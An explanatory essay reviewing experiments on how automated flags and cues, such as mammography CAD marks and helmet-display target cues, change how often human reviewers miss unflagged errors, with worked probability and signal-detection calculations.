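When time is short, a reviewer should usually check the flagged steps first. Suppose the reviewer has 500 minutes for the 1,000 steps, and each check takes a minute and always reveals any error in the step. Without flags, the reviewer can check half of the steps and find about 25 of the 50 errors. With flags, the reviewer can check all 135 flagged steps and 365 of the others, and find about 44 errors.

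The reviewer now finds 42% of the unflagged errors, down from 50%, because they check only 365 of the 865 unflagged steps. An experimenter would be right to record this as a loss, even though the reviewer has used the time well and found 19 more errors overall.

People can also look at something doubtful and rationally dismiss it because it has no flag. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work through an example in which a person and an alarm are equally good at detecting a signal. The signal is present half the time, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Without the alarm, the person should report a signal whenever the likelihood ratio, a measure of the evidence for a signal, is above 0.5. This threshold falls to 0.27 if the alarm sounds and rises to 1.37 if it stays silent.

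On these figures, a perfectly rational person working alone detects 88% of signals. With the alarm, they detect only 57% of the signals it misses but more of those it flags, so their overall detection rate stays at about 88%. The benefit is fewer false reports, which fall from 58% to 45% of the trials without a signal. So a large drop in detection of unflagged errors does not by itself show that a reviewer is careless or biased.

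### When that argument fails

The argument depends on the reviewer knowing how good the flagger is. If the reviewer believes it catches 80% of bad steps but it actually catches 40%, then 3.4% of unflagged steps are bad, nearly three times the share the reviewer expects.

People don't always notice when software starts to miss more. Alberdi and colleagues assembled a follow-up test set in which the software missed far more cancers than in the original trial. The 20 readers had all taken part in that trial, and ten of them filled in a questionnaire after the follow-up. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful, because fewer seemed distracting.

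Meyer and Kuchar calculate that an aid half as sensitive as its user can improve the user's sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from noise, by at most about 8%, and that a user who trusts such an aid too much can do worse than when working alone. In the experiments they review, people gave too much weight to aids with little or no value, but usually gave too little to accurate ones. In one early experiment, however, participants seemed to pay less attention to a sound they had to detect when a highly accurate visual cue accompanied it.

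Errors can also become more common while the flagger's accuracy stays the same. If the share of bad steps rises from 5% to 20%, an unflagged step has a 5.3% chance of being bad, about the same as any step had before the rise. Alberdi and colleagues' readers faced both a change of this kind and a less sensitive flagger. In each of the earlier sets, at most a quarter of the unmarked mammograms showed cancer, compared with a third in the new set.

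Even when a reviewer estimates the risk accurately, skipping unflagged steps is a mistake if the errors among them are serious enough. In the original example, a reviewer must check about 87 unflagged steps to find one error. Skipping them makes sense if missing an error is as bad as having to do 50 more checks. If it is as bad as having to do 200, the reviewer should check them all and ask for more time if necessary. If there is no more time, the reviewer should still check flagged steps first, unless errors in the unflagged steps do more than about 26 times as much harm as errors in the flagged ones.

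### When people and software find the same cases hard

Errors that are hard for the software are often hard for people too, as the trial of 50 readers showed. The human-machine diversity model of Strigini and colleagues gives a way to calculate the effect. If the flagger and the reviewer work separately, the chance that both miss a problem is:

P(both miss) = (flagger's average miss rate × reviewer's average miss rate) + covariance

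The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. It is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both.

Suppose half of the cases are easy and half are hard, and the flagger and the reviewer each miss 10% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. They both miss 1% of the easy cases (0.1 × 0.1) and 25% of the hard ones (0.5 × 0.5), which averages 13%. Each misses 30% of cases overall, so if their misses were unrelated, they would both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The extra 4 points are the covariance between their miss rates.

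In this example the reviewer never sees a flag, yet misses 43% of the cases the flagger missed (13/30) and only 24% of those it caught (17/70). Strigini and colleagues measure how closely readers' successes follow the software's, and they warn that this measure can also be high for a mix of easy and hard cases, even if the software has no effect on the reader within either group.

The covariance can also be negative. If the flagger missed 50% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, its average miss rate would still be 30%, but only 5% of cases would get past both the flagger and the person. A flagger that does well on the cases people find hard is therefore more useful than its sensitivity alone suggests.

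A missing flag is also weaker evidence that an item is good when the item is hard to judge. Suppose that 5% of both easy and hard items are bad, and that the flagger flags 10% of good ones. With the miss rates above, an unflagged item has a 0.6% chance of being bad if it is easy to judge and a 2.8% chance if it is hard. A reviewer who relies on the flagger's average performance would put both at 1.7%, and so would underestimate the risk for hard items, which they are also most likely to misjudge themselves.

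## Laboratory searches with controlled marks

The tumours that mammography software misses are mostly ones that people also find difficult to detect, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the software's marks. In a laboratory, researchers can choose which targets to mark. If the unmarked targets are as easy to see as the marked ones, any difference in detection must come from the marks or from chance. Researchers can also track people's eyes to learn whether they looked at the targets they missed.

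### A letter hidden in noise

*When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) reports two experiments with a total of 47 untrained volunteers. In the first, volunteers searched for a letter T among Ls in visual noise that made the letters hard to see. Some searched without marks, while others had a simulated CAD system that marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors (the Ls).

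People who searched without marks found 81% of the targets. People who searched with marks found 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones. The two sets of targets were otherwise equivalent, so 81% is the baseline for both. With marks, detection was 16 percentage points higher for marked targets and 25 points lower for unmarked ones.

The accounting formula weights these effects by the share of targets that the system marked:

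change in detection = 0.75 × (97 − 81) − 0.25 × (81 − 56) = 12 − 6.25 = 5.75 percentage points

Out of 100 targets, people would find about 87 with the marks and 81 without them. At the same detection rates, the marks would lower overall detection if the system marked fewer than about 61% of targets. They would also do more harm than good if missing an unmarked target were more than about twice as bad as missing a marked one.

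Yet Drew told the radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, that the benefit and the cost roughly balanced and left no net benefit. That description fits another measure, d′ ("d-prime"), which did not change significantly. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone can tell targets from everything else, however ready they are to report one:

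d′ = z(share of targets reported) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who reports targets and non-targets equally often has a d′ of zero.

Suppose people without marks reported 81% of targets and raised false alarms on 5% of trials without a target. Their d′ would be 0.88 + 1.64 = 2.52. If people with marks reported 87% of targets but raised false alarms on 8% of those trials, their d′ would be about the same. They would find more targets only because they said "yes" more often. These false alarm rates are invented. The marks could also have improved d′ by an amount too small to detect with so few people in the experiment.

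Eye tracking helps explain the 25-point loss. People given marks spent much more time on the marked areas and less time searching elsewhere, and they were more likely to never look at an unmarked target. Response times did not differ between the two groups, so people given marks were not finishing sooner.

This is consistent with marks drawing attention away from the rest of the image, and also with people deliberately spending limited time where a target is most likely to be. It fits less well with the all-clear explanation, which requires people to have looked at the target.

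### Hard to find or hard to identify

The second experiment used targets that were easy to see but hard to identify. People could already see where each item was, so a mark gave them information about what it was. This time Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found no significant loss on unmarked targets.

People with marks again examined less of the image than people without them. This matters more when targets are faint, because people miss any that are in the parts they skip. When every item stands out, they can notice one from a distance and then look directly at it. The contrast suggests that marks do the most harm when people have to search for a problem before they can judge it. For example, someone checking a list of 20 prescriptions one by one will look at all of them, flagged or not, but someone skimming a 200-page contract may never reach the clause with the unflagged error.

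But the marks in the second experiment brought no clear benefit either. People may have paid them little attention when deciding what an item was, in which case a missing mark would not have misled them. The all-clear explanation predicts a loss in this experiment, because the system marked 75% of targets and only 10% of distractors. A missing mark should therefore have divided the odds that an item was a target by 3.6 (0.90/0.25). However, a small loss could have gone undetected, and people might have relied more on missing marks if they had found the marks useful.

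### When targets are rare

Half of the trials in these experiments had a target, a far higher share than in breast screening. Even without marks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

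Part of the explanation is that people stop searching sooner, since a quick "no" is nearly always right when very few displays contain a target. People may also demand more evidence before they report a target, and some press the "no" key out of habit and notice the mistake a moment later.

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied the rarity of tumours and marks together. They pasted images of tumours into real mammograms from women without cancer and tested 24 volunteers in each of five experiments. Volunteers pressed one key if they saw a tumour and another if they did not. They could correct a mistaken key press on the next trial, and the researchers counted only the misses that remained.

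In the first experiment, people searched unmarked mammograms for one particular tumour. They missed 0.7% of tumours when half of the mammograms had one and 10.2% when 2% did. Without the correction key, they would have missed 18.5% in the 2% condition.

The second experiment added a red box as a simulated CAD mark. In each condition, 100 mammograms had a tumour. Of these, 60 had a box around the tumour, 20 had a box somewhere else and 20 had no box. About a quarter of the mammograms without a tumour also had a box. The researchers told participants that the box would probably show them the tumour if there was one, but that it could be in the wrong place or missing.

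When tumours were rare, people missed 5.6% of those inside a box, 14.8% of those on a mammogram with a box elsewhere, and 25.8% of those on a mammogram with no box. The 25.8% miss rate was significantly higher than the 10.2% rate in the experiment without boxes. When half of the mammograms had a tumour, the three miss rates were 0.1%, 2.5% and 1.7%.

Distraction can't explain why people missed the most tumours when there was no box to distract them. Satisfaction of search can't explain it either, because no mammogram had a second tumour to find first. But people had good reason to search a mammogram without a box less carefully. We can calculate how likely such a mammogram was to have a tumour from the number of trials of each type:

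| Share of mammograms with a tumour | Chance of a tumour if there is a box | Chance of a tumour if there is no box |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 21% |
| 2% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

About one in five mammograms without a box still had a tumour when tumours were common, compared with about one in 190 when they were rare. People also responded faster when there was no box. When tumours were rare, they took an average of 0.67 seconds on tumour-free mammograms without a box and 0.75 seconds on those with one. A misplaced box may therefore have done some good by making people look a little longer.

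Weighting the three miss rates by the number of tumours in each group gives an overall miss rate of 11.5% with boxes, compared with 10.2% in the experiment without them. The boxes reduced misses among the 60% of tumours they marked correctly, but increased misses among the other 40%, which cancelled the gain.

The 10.2% comes from different people, who saw 1,000 mammograms in the low-prevalence condition. The people with boxes saw 5,000 over five sessions, so tiredness or boredom could have caused some of their extra misses. Comparing the three types of trial within the second experiment avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the boxes made detection worse than having no boxes.

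### More kinds of tumour, and a different pattern

Because radiologists don't look for one particular tumour, Kunar and colleagues used eight different masses in the remaining experiments, four cancerous and four benign. In the low-prevalence condition, 4% of the mammograms had a mass, and half of those masses were cancerous. The third experiment had no boxes, the fourth had them, and the fifth repeated only the high-prevalence part of the fourth with new volunteers.

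The table gives the percentage of cancerous masses that people missed. In each row, the figure for searches without boxes comes from different people than the other three.

| Task and prevalence | Experiment without boxes | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box on the mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tumour, 50% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| One tumour, 2% | 10.2 | 5.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| Eight masses, 50% | 8.5 | 2.1 | 24.8 | 13.5 |
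| Eight masses, 50%, new volunteers | 8.5 | 2.6 | 17.7 | 14.6 |
| Eight masses, 4% | 20.0 | 3.0 | 24.4 | 16.3 |

With eight masses to look for, a misplaced box was worse than no box, the reverse of the earlier result at low prevalence. Without boxes, people missed 8.5% of cancers when masses were common and 20.0% when they were rare, but with boxes they missed about the same share at either prevalence.

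Kunar and colleagues first suspected that habits from the long low-prevalence sessions had carried over into the other condition. The fifth experiment tested this by leaving those sessions out, and the miss rates still did not differ significantly from those at low prevalence. They suggest instead that people could not keep so many possible targets in mind, and trusted the box to save effort.

At low prevalence, people in the experiment with boxes missed 16.3% of the cancers on mammograms that had no box, compared with 20.0% in the experiment without boxes. But they also reported a mass far more often when there was none, on 32% of the empty mammograms that had no box, compared with 13% in the other experiment. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of 1.4 with boxes and 2.0 without. So people with boxes were worse at telling unboxed mammograms with cancer from empty ones, even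 though they missed fewer of the cancers.

When the boxes were misplaced, people probably overlooked more than the 24% to 25% of cancers that the table shows, because they only had to say whether a mass was present, not where. In the fourth experiment, they reported a mass on nearly half of the empty mammograms that had a box, presumably because something inside it looked suspicious. They must sometimes have done the same when the real mass was outside the box, and the researchers would have counted those answers as correct.

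This may also explain a result that puzzled the researchers. After reporting a mass, people had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. In the fourth experiment, they identified cancers correctly 74% of the time when there was no box and 60% of the time when the box was elsewhere. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that a mass outside the box was benign. That would fit the all-clear explanation but conflict with the second letter experiment. But some people may not have seen the cancer at all and may have classified whatever was in the box. In the fifth experiment, where people reported far fewer masses on empty mammograms, the drop was smaller, from 81% to 72%.

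### Does rarity increase the loss?

The table shows opposite effects of prevalence. With one tumour to look for, the loss on cancers without a box grew from 1 percentage point at high prevalence to about 16 at low prevalence. With eight masses, the loss was 5 points at high prevalence and zero at low prevalence, at least if we count only misses.

Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tracked people's eyes as they searched for common or rare targets in an artificial task modelled on breast screening. Ordinary marks, which simply appear on likely places, made people more likely to miss unmarked targets, and this effect was again larger when targets were rare. The researchers found no such increase in misses with an interactive system.

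The loss may grow because, as targets become rarer, an unmarked image becomes less likely to contain one, so people have less reason to keep searching it. This should matter most when the target is obvious once someone looks at it, as it was for the people who had only one tumour to find. If the target is hard to recognise, many misses will happen after people have looked at it, and searching for longer will not prevent those. Kunar and colleagues did not track eye movements in their experiments, so we don't know whether this explains why the two tasks gave different results.

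The reason readers miss tumours may therefore affect whether a loss measured in an experiment with many cancers is too high or too low for breast screening.

### Untrained volunteers and one-second decisions

Experiments on real screening are slow. Kunar and colleagues describe one in which researchers added mammograms with known cancers to a clinic's normal work, and it took six months to collect 50 readings of mammograms with cancer. In the low-prevalence part of their own second experiment, 24 volunteers provided 2,400 such readings. Studying rare targets and several kinds of mark in such numbers is practical only in a laboratory.

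But the volunteers worked much faster than radiologists do. The researchers asked them to respond as quickly and accurately as possible, and with rare tumours they typically took about a second. A radiologist has time to examine the whole image and go back to a doubtful area. Extra misses caused by stopping after two-thirds of a second might disappear in a reading that lasts a minute.

The tumours were also unusually easy to recognise. Kunar and colleagues placed each one so that anyone who looked straight at it could clearly distinguish it, and checked beforehand that the volunteers could recognise it. Most misses with a single tumour were therefore probably failures to look or hasty key presses. Radiologists, by contrast, often look at an abnormality and still miss it, as in the chest X-ray study described earlier. If their main difficulty is recognising a tumour, the second letter experiment,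 which found no significant loss, may be a better guide than the first. But radiologists do sometimes fail to look at a tumour, and marks could make those misses more common.

The simulated marks were more informative than those of some real systems. Boxes appeared on about a quarter of the mammograms without a tumour, while the software in the British study by Gilbert and colleagues marked 64% of such mammograms. The volunteers therefore had more reason to trust a box and to relax when there wasn't one. Current software may produce fewer false marks than that older system, which would make its marks more like the simulated ones.

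Other conditions may also have encouraged people to rely on the boxes. The researchers told them that the box was there to help. A stronger warning might have made them more careful, a possibility that later experiments tested. Nobody told them after each answer whether it was right, so they could not easily learn how many tumours they were missing. Radiologists have a similar problem, since a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening, up to three years later in Britain. But unlike radiologists, who know that a woman could die if they miss a cancer, the volunteers risked nothing by missing a pasted tumour.

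The boxes also appeared at the same time as the mammogram, whereas many radiologists using CAD first read the image without marks. Reading it unmarked should prevent the marks from distracting them during the first search. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested whether non-experts search less thoroughly at first when they know that marks will follow.

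## Military and aviation displays that cue expected targets

In the laboratory searches that used marks, the system missed some targets of the same kind as those it marked. In the 1990s, US Army-funded researchers at the University of Illinois tested what happens when the unmarked target is of a kind the system never marks. They were studying helmet-mounted displays, which show symbols on a visor or eyepiece, overlaid on the wearer's view of the surroundings.

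Aviation researchers already knew of a similar problem with head-up displays, which put flight data in the pilot's view of the outside world. Wickens and Ververs's *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (1998) describes earlier studies in which pilots landing with such a display overlooked obstacles on the runway or reacted to them more slowly. Researchers call it attentional tunnelling when people concentrate on the displayed information and miss unexpected events elsewhere.

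### A nuclear device near a tank

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested eight civilians and eight Army personnel. Each sat in a small room with pictures of hilly terrain on three walls, wearing glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. On every trial, the terrain contained one ordinary target: a tank, a soldier or a land mine. The system cued all the tanks, none of the soldiers and half the mines. The cue, which was never wrong, was an arrow pointing towards the target until the target came into view, and then a frame.

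On 10% of trials, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The system never cued the device. The researchers gave it a higher contrast than the other targets, so it was easier to see. They also told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else.

Participants found about 98% of the ordinary targets. They found the device on 72% of trials when it was near an uncued soldier, but on only 53% when it was near a cued tank.

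The cue made the search for ordinary targets much faster. People found nearly all the mines without it, so it did not significantly increase the share they found. If we count only detections, as in the accounting for flags, the cue produced almost no gain on ordinary targets and a 19-point loss on the most important one.

Tanks and soldiers differ in more than the cue, which weakens the comparison. If tanks are easier to find even without a cue, people may have overlooked some devices for that reason. The researchers point out that they never compared tanks and soldiers without cues. Mines would have provided a cleaner test because the system cued only half of them, but no device appeared with a mine.

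### A race between two targets

Participants could report only one object per trial. Someone who reported the tank could not go on to find the device, so a "miss" in this experiment means the person reported the ordinary target first. A reviewer who has dealt with a flagged item can usually keep reading and might still find the other problem.

The cue could therefore have caused misses just by making the tank quicker to find. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give a standard formula for how long people take to find a target when they inspect objects one at a time:

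search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to inspect and reject one, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. On average, people inspect half of the objects before they reach the target. With a perfect cue they inspect only one, so the time falls to a + T. In an earlier experiment with 32 objects placed around a room, a cue cut the average time from about 10 seconds to 5. Warden and colleagues estimate from this that a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.33 seconds.

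If one of the other objects is more important than the target, a person who searches in random order has a 50% chance of inspecting it before reaching the target, whereas a person who follows the cue goes straight to the target and inspects nothing else. The cue therefore removes the chance of finding the more important object along the way, even if it doesn't hold attention in any special way.

In the experiment with the nuclear device, Yeh and colleagues placed the devices where people would probably look on their way to the ordinary target. That may be why people still found half of the devices near cued tanks. They found those devices faster than the ones near soldiers, as we would expect if they had to notice a device before they reached the tank.

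### When a missing flag is no evidence

A missing flag can be good evidence that an item is sound, but only for the kinds of problem the flagger can detect. In this experiment, if the researchers divided the devices evenly between tanks and soldiers, a device appeared in one in ten cued trials and one in ten uncued trials, so the cue gave people no reason to think a device was less likely.

The same is true of the long procedure in the earlier example, in which 5% of all steps were bad but only 1.2% of the unflagged ones. Suppose that another 1% of steps, flagged and unflagged alike, contain a kind of error the flagger was not built to find. These errors make up a sixth of all errors but nearly half of those in unflagged steps. Raising the flagger's sensitivity to the errors it was built to find would increase that share further.

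### Symbols fixed to the world or to the screen

Yeh and colleagues gave half of the participants a display fixed to the world. Its symbols moved as the person's head turned, so the arrow kept pointing directly at the target, and the frame then appeared around the target. The other half had a display fixed to the screen. Its arrow stayed near the bottom of the view, and the frame appeared in the same place, so the frame showed only that the target was somewhere in view.

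People with the world-fixed display found the nuclear device about 17% more often. The researchers suggest that symbols attached to the terrain help people attend to the display and the terrain together. However, the difference was statistically significant only when the device was near a soldier, and each group had only eight people.

The results do not fully support the abstract's claim that the world-fixed display reduced the tunnelling. The display seemed to help whether or not there was a cue, so people may have found more devices overall while the cue did as much harm as before. It also made people slower to report a target's compass direction, because the compass scale could move out of view. They were also less accurate at telling friendly targets from hostile ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

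### Less reliable cues and more realistic images

In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) had sixteen military personnel look for camouflaged targets in simulated terrain, using a cue that was either always right or right 75% of the time. The terrain was shown in more or less detail. Half of the participants steered through it, and the others watched the route that someone else had steered.

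Cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. But when the cue was less reliable, people found more of the unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object.

This resembles the behaviour of the ideal observer described earlier, which gives less weight to uncued places as a cue becomes more reliable, but that reasoning applies only to targets the cue is meant to locate. A perfect cue for tanks is no better than a poor one as evidence about something else. People may have extended their trust in the cue to unrelated targets. Or, when the cue sometimes failed, they may have searched more widely and found the unexpected targets by chance.

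Yeh, Wickens and colleagues (2001), in *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, found that people trusted a cue less when it was less precise, and spread their attention more widely after it unexpectedly failed. This suggests that a reviewer who has seen a flagger fail may search more broadly. The benefit doesn't justify making a flagger worse on purpose, because people would also find fewer of the ordinary problems or take longer to find them.

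Neither the realism of the images nor steering through the terrain directly affected how much people trusted the display. Later experiments with augmented reality suggest that the realism of the cue itself may matter more.

### The cue, the clutter and the position of the display

Even when a symbol on a visor doesn't direct attention, it can make the wearer miss a target by covering it or making the view harder to search. Researchers call this clutter. A hand-held screen can also cause misses, because a person looking down at it can't watch the terrain.

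Wickens and Ververs studied display clutter and position in flight simulators, without cueing the target. Pilots followed flight instructions and watched for other aircraft. They detected the aircraft better when the flight data appeared in their forward view than when it appeared lower down, where they had to look back and forth more. Extra data made detection worse in both positions, but dimming it reduced this effect for aircraft.

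These pilots did better with the head-up display, while pilots in the earlier landing studies missed obstacles on the runway. One likely reason is that the two groups had different expectations. In the first of the two simulator experiments, each pilot saw an aircraft about 72 times and knew to look for it, whereas few pilots expect an obstacle on a runway they have permission to use.

*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a hand-held one. When the display showed little else, people did better on cued targets with the helmet-mounted display because they looked back and forth less. They did no better on uncued targets. When the helmet-mounted display also showed irrelevant information, people detected targets less well than with the hand-held one, and the loss grew as they had more information to inspect.

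*Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology* (Foyle, Dowell and Hooey, 2001) describes an earlier study that traced tunnelling to symbols placed near the part of the outside scene that the pilot needed to see.

The display's position can't explain the 19-point loss in the experiment with the nuclear device, because people wore the same display on cued and uncued trials. Clutter probably doesn't explain it either, because the cue added only an arrow or a frame to a display that already showed a compass scale and a second task, and the device stood out more than the other targets. The remaining possible explanations are the cue's effect on where people looked and when they stopped looking, and any difference between tanks and soldiers.

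### Recent experiments with augmented reality

Researchers at Colorado State University, including Wickens, have returned to these questions with augmented-reality headsets. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022), 25 people looked for a particular object among 32 around the room. They took an average of 10.2 seconds without a cue, 4.9 seconds with an arrow pointing to the object, and 6.7 seconds with a small map of the room that highlighted the object. With a picture of the object, which did not show its location, they took 9.2 seconds, and the difference from no cue could be due to chance.

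In the same experiment, searches were 0.8 seconds faster on average when cues were in the centre of the view than when they were 15 degrees lower. The gain was 2.2 seconds for the picture but zero for the map, perhaps because the map was so complicated that it obscured the room when it was in the centre.

The 2023 experiment had 56 participants and 48 objects. The cue was always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other. When the cues were right, the arrow and the map helped more than the picture. But when the most effective cue was wrong, participants were more likely to follow it without checking the object. A world-fixed arrow may be especially convincing because it seems to belong to the object it points at.

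Following a wrong arrow is a compliance error, and it doesn't show whether people would overlook a more important object that the system never cues. Three experiments in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) included such an object. People searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a less expected, higher-priority target that was never cued. The first experiment used a wide desktop display, the second an augmented-reality headset, and the third a moving scene in virtual reality.

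Cues made the search more efficient in all three studies, and people often followed incorrect cues. However, Warden found only a trend towards missing the high-priority target when there was a cue.

### Too few surprises to measure

A target has to be rare to be unexpected, so weak results are a common risk in this kind of experiment. In the experiment by Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, each block of 20 trials had two nuclear devices. Each participant completed ten blocks in each of two viewing conditions and was shown about 40 devices, or 20 near tanks and 20 near soldiers if the split was even.

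The table gives approximate margins of error for the cue's effect in an experiment with 16 people, assuming they find about 60% of the important targets. The margins include only chance variation from trial to trial, and differences between people would widen them.

| Important targets seen by each person | 95% margin of error for the cue's effect |
|---|---|
| 20 with a cue and 20 without | ±8 percentage points |
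| 5 with a cue and 5 without | ±15 points |
| 1 with a cue and 1 without | ±34 points |
| 1 in total, with a cue for half of the people | ±48 points |

A true loss of 19 points would nearly always be significant in the first design and would usually go undetected in the last two. But someone who has been told about the device and has already seen 30 is hardly surprised by the next one. The last design is closest to the case of an obstacle on a runway, because a pilot who has encountered one in the simulator will look for another. Researchers would need about 600 people to measure the effect of a real surprise as precisely as in the first design.

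Warden's trend is therefore weak evidence that cueing no longer makes people miss uncued targets. The effect may also have been smaller in those experiments because the cues were sometimes wrong. Yeh and Wickens found less tunnelling with unreliable cues, and the cue in the nuclear device experiment was always correct.

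## Mammogram readers tested with and without prompts

Professional mammogram readers are trained to find tumours and know that the software misses some. If its marks, which many medical papers call prompts, still lead these readers to miss more of the unmarked tumours, lack of skill can't be the only cause.

*Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001) varied the quality of the software's marks on the same mammograms. Seven radiologists read 120 cases, 85 with abnormalities, in five versions. One version had no marks. In the others, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and made an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

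With the best marks (90% and 0.5), the radiologists were significantly more accurate than with none. Their accuracy fell as the marks got worse, and they missed significantly more abnormalities in the unmarked areas. All seven showed the same trend. Radiologists who realised that the software was missing half of the abnormalities would have had good reason to search the unmarked areas harder, so either these radiologists didn't realise it or they couldn't make up for it.

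Of the 95 abnormalities, the software left about 10 unmarked when it caught 90% and about 48 when it caught 50%. Some of the change may have come from the 48 being harder or easier to see than the 10.

False marks mainly affected the detection of masses, while missing marks mainly affected the detection of calcifications. Calcifications are tiny and easy to overlook, so a mark may help mostly by showing where they are. A mass can look much like normal tissue, and each false mark gives the radiologist another patch of tissue to judge.

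### The British trial

Two people usually read each mammogram in Britain. Paul Taylor and colleagues at University College London ran the trial of 50 readers to find out whether a radiographer with CAD could replace the second radiologist. They recruited 30 radiologists, 15 trained radiographers and 5 breast clinicians.

Radiologists had found 40 of the 60 cancers at screening. The other 20 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. A panel had reviewed the old mammograms and decided that the original readers should have found these 20.

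The readers examined the films in the usual way, then looked at a paper printout with the marks on it. Each reader did the sessions with and without marks in a random order, at least a week apart. That is shorter than the FDA's current standard of four weeks, but because the order was random, memory should not have favoured either condition.

CAD had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity, but when the same reader saw the same case with and without CAD, they changed their decision about whether to call the woman back about 28% of the time. A modest effect of the marks would be hard to detect among so many changes.

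### A test set full of software misses

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports the results for the follow-up set of 30 cancers and 30 healthy cases. Of the 20 cancers the software missed, 11 had marks only in the wrong place and 9 had no marks.

The researchers did not want the readers to notice how much the software missed, so they made the new set the same size as each set in the trial, with nearly as many correctly marked cancers. Nobody told the readers that the software would do worse.

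The researchers first planned to test readers only with CAD. Twenty readers from the trial took this test and found 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% with CAD in the trial. Either the marks had misled them or the new cancers were unusually hard to detect. To find out which, the researchers had 19 other readers review the same cases without CAD. These readers found 68% of the cancers.

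The table gives the share of women that each group called back. The last column gives the odds of a call-back with CAD divided by the odds without it. Odds make the rows easier to compare, because a rate of 90% can't rise as far as a rate of 12%.

| Mammograms | Number | With CAD | Without CAD | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Cancer, marked only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% | 0.58 |
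| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% | 0.31 |
| Healthy, marked | 12 | 8% | 13% | 0.58 |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 6% | 12% | 0.47 |

The 25-point gap on cancers without marks is the largest in the table and is highly significant. The 13-point gap on cancers with marks only elsewhere is also significant. But readers with CAD also called back fewer women in every other row, including women whose tumours the software had correctly marked. That 9-point difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a missing mark can't explain it.

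### Different groups or different marks?

The two groups might have read differently even without CAD. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second test only after seeing the results of the first. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. Only 11 of those 19 had taken part in the trial. All five ratios in the table are below 1, as they would be if the readers with CAD were simply less inclined to call women back.

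The software may also have affected how readers judged every case, not only those with unflagged tumours. In the new set, 27 of the 60 mammograms had no marks, compared with roughly 7 to 13 in each set of the trial. Readers who were used to the software may have taken this as a sign that the set contained few cancers, and so demanded more evidence. Eight of the ten who answered the questionnaire thought the proportion of cancers in the new set was the same as in the earlier sets or lower, but it was higher.

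Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. The researchers showed six senior readers from the second group where each cancer was and asked how hard it was to detect. Some of these readers could not see certain cancers even with a magnifying glass. The researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible, four of which had no marks, and excluded all six when they repeated the analysis. Among the remaining women whose cancers had no marks, readers with CAD called back 33% and readers without CAD called back 54%.

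This gap of 21 points is still highly significant, but it is based on five cancers. The odds ratio is now 0.42, close to the 0.47 for correctly marked cancers. So with the doubtful cancers excluded, a general reluctance to call women back could explain most of the gap.

Comparing the results before and after removing the four invisible cancers without marks shows that readers with CAD called these women back about 6% of the time and readers without CAD about 36%. If nobody could see the tumours, the readers without CAD must have been reacting to something else. The senior readers rated nearly all of the six mammograms as poor in quality and very dense, with a lot of tissue that can hide a tumour. Perhaps readers without CAD called these women back because they were unsure, while readers with CAD were reassured by the absence of marks. In practice, a call-back might still have saved a woman's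 life, even though the reader would not have found the tumour on the mammogram.

### The same readers with and without marks

In a study published in 2006, Stephen Taplin and colleagues at Group Health Cooperative, a health system in Seattle, avoided the problem of separate groups by having the same 19 radiologists read mammograms with and without CAD. They drew the 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 taken between 1996 and 1998.

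Overall sensitivity did not change, and specificity rose from 72% to 75%, according to HealthDay (2006). But sensitivity fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for visible tumours that the software left unmarked, so the radiologists missed about a fifth of the unmarked tumours they would otherwise have found. Taplin told Patient Care Online that the radiologists may have trusted the software's interpretation over their own.

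The higher specificity means the radiologists also called back fewer healthy women, so they may again have been less ready to call anyone back. But their odds of calling back a woman with an unmarked tumour fell by about 28%, compared with about 14% for a healthy woman. Since overall sensitivity held steady, their sensitivity to marked tumours can't have fallen as much. This is better evidence of a loss specific to unmarked tumours than the comparison of the two British groups, although the loss is much smaller.

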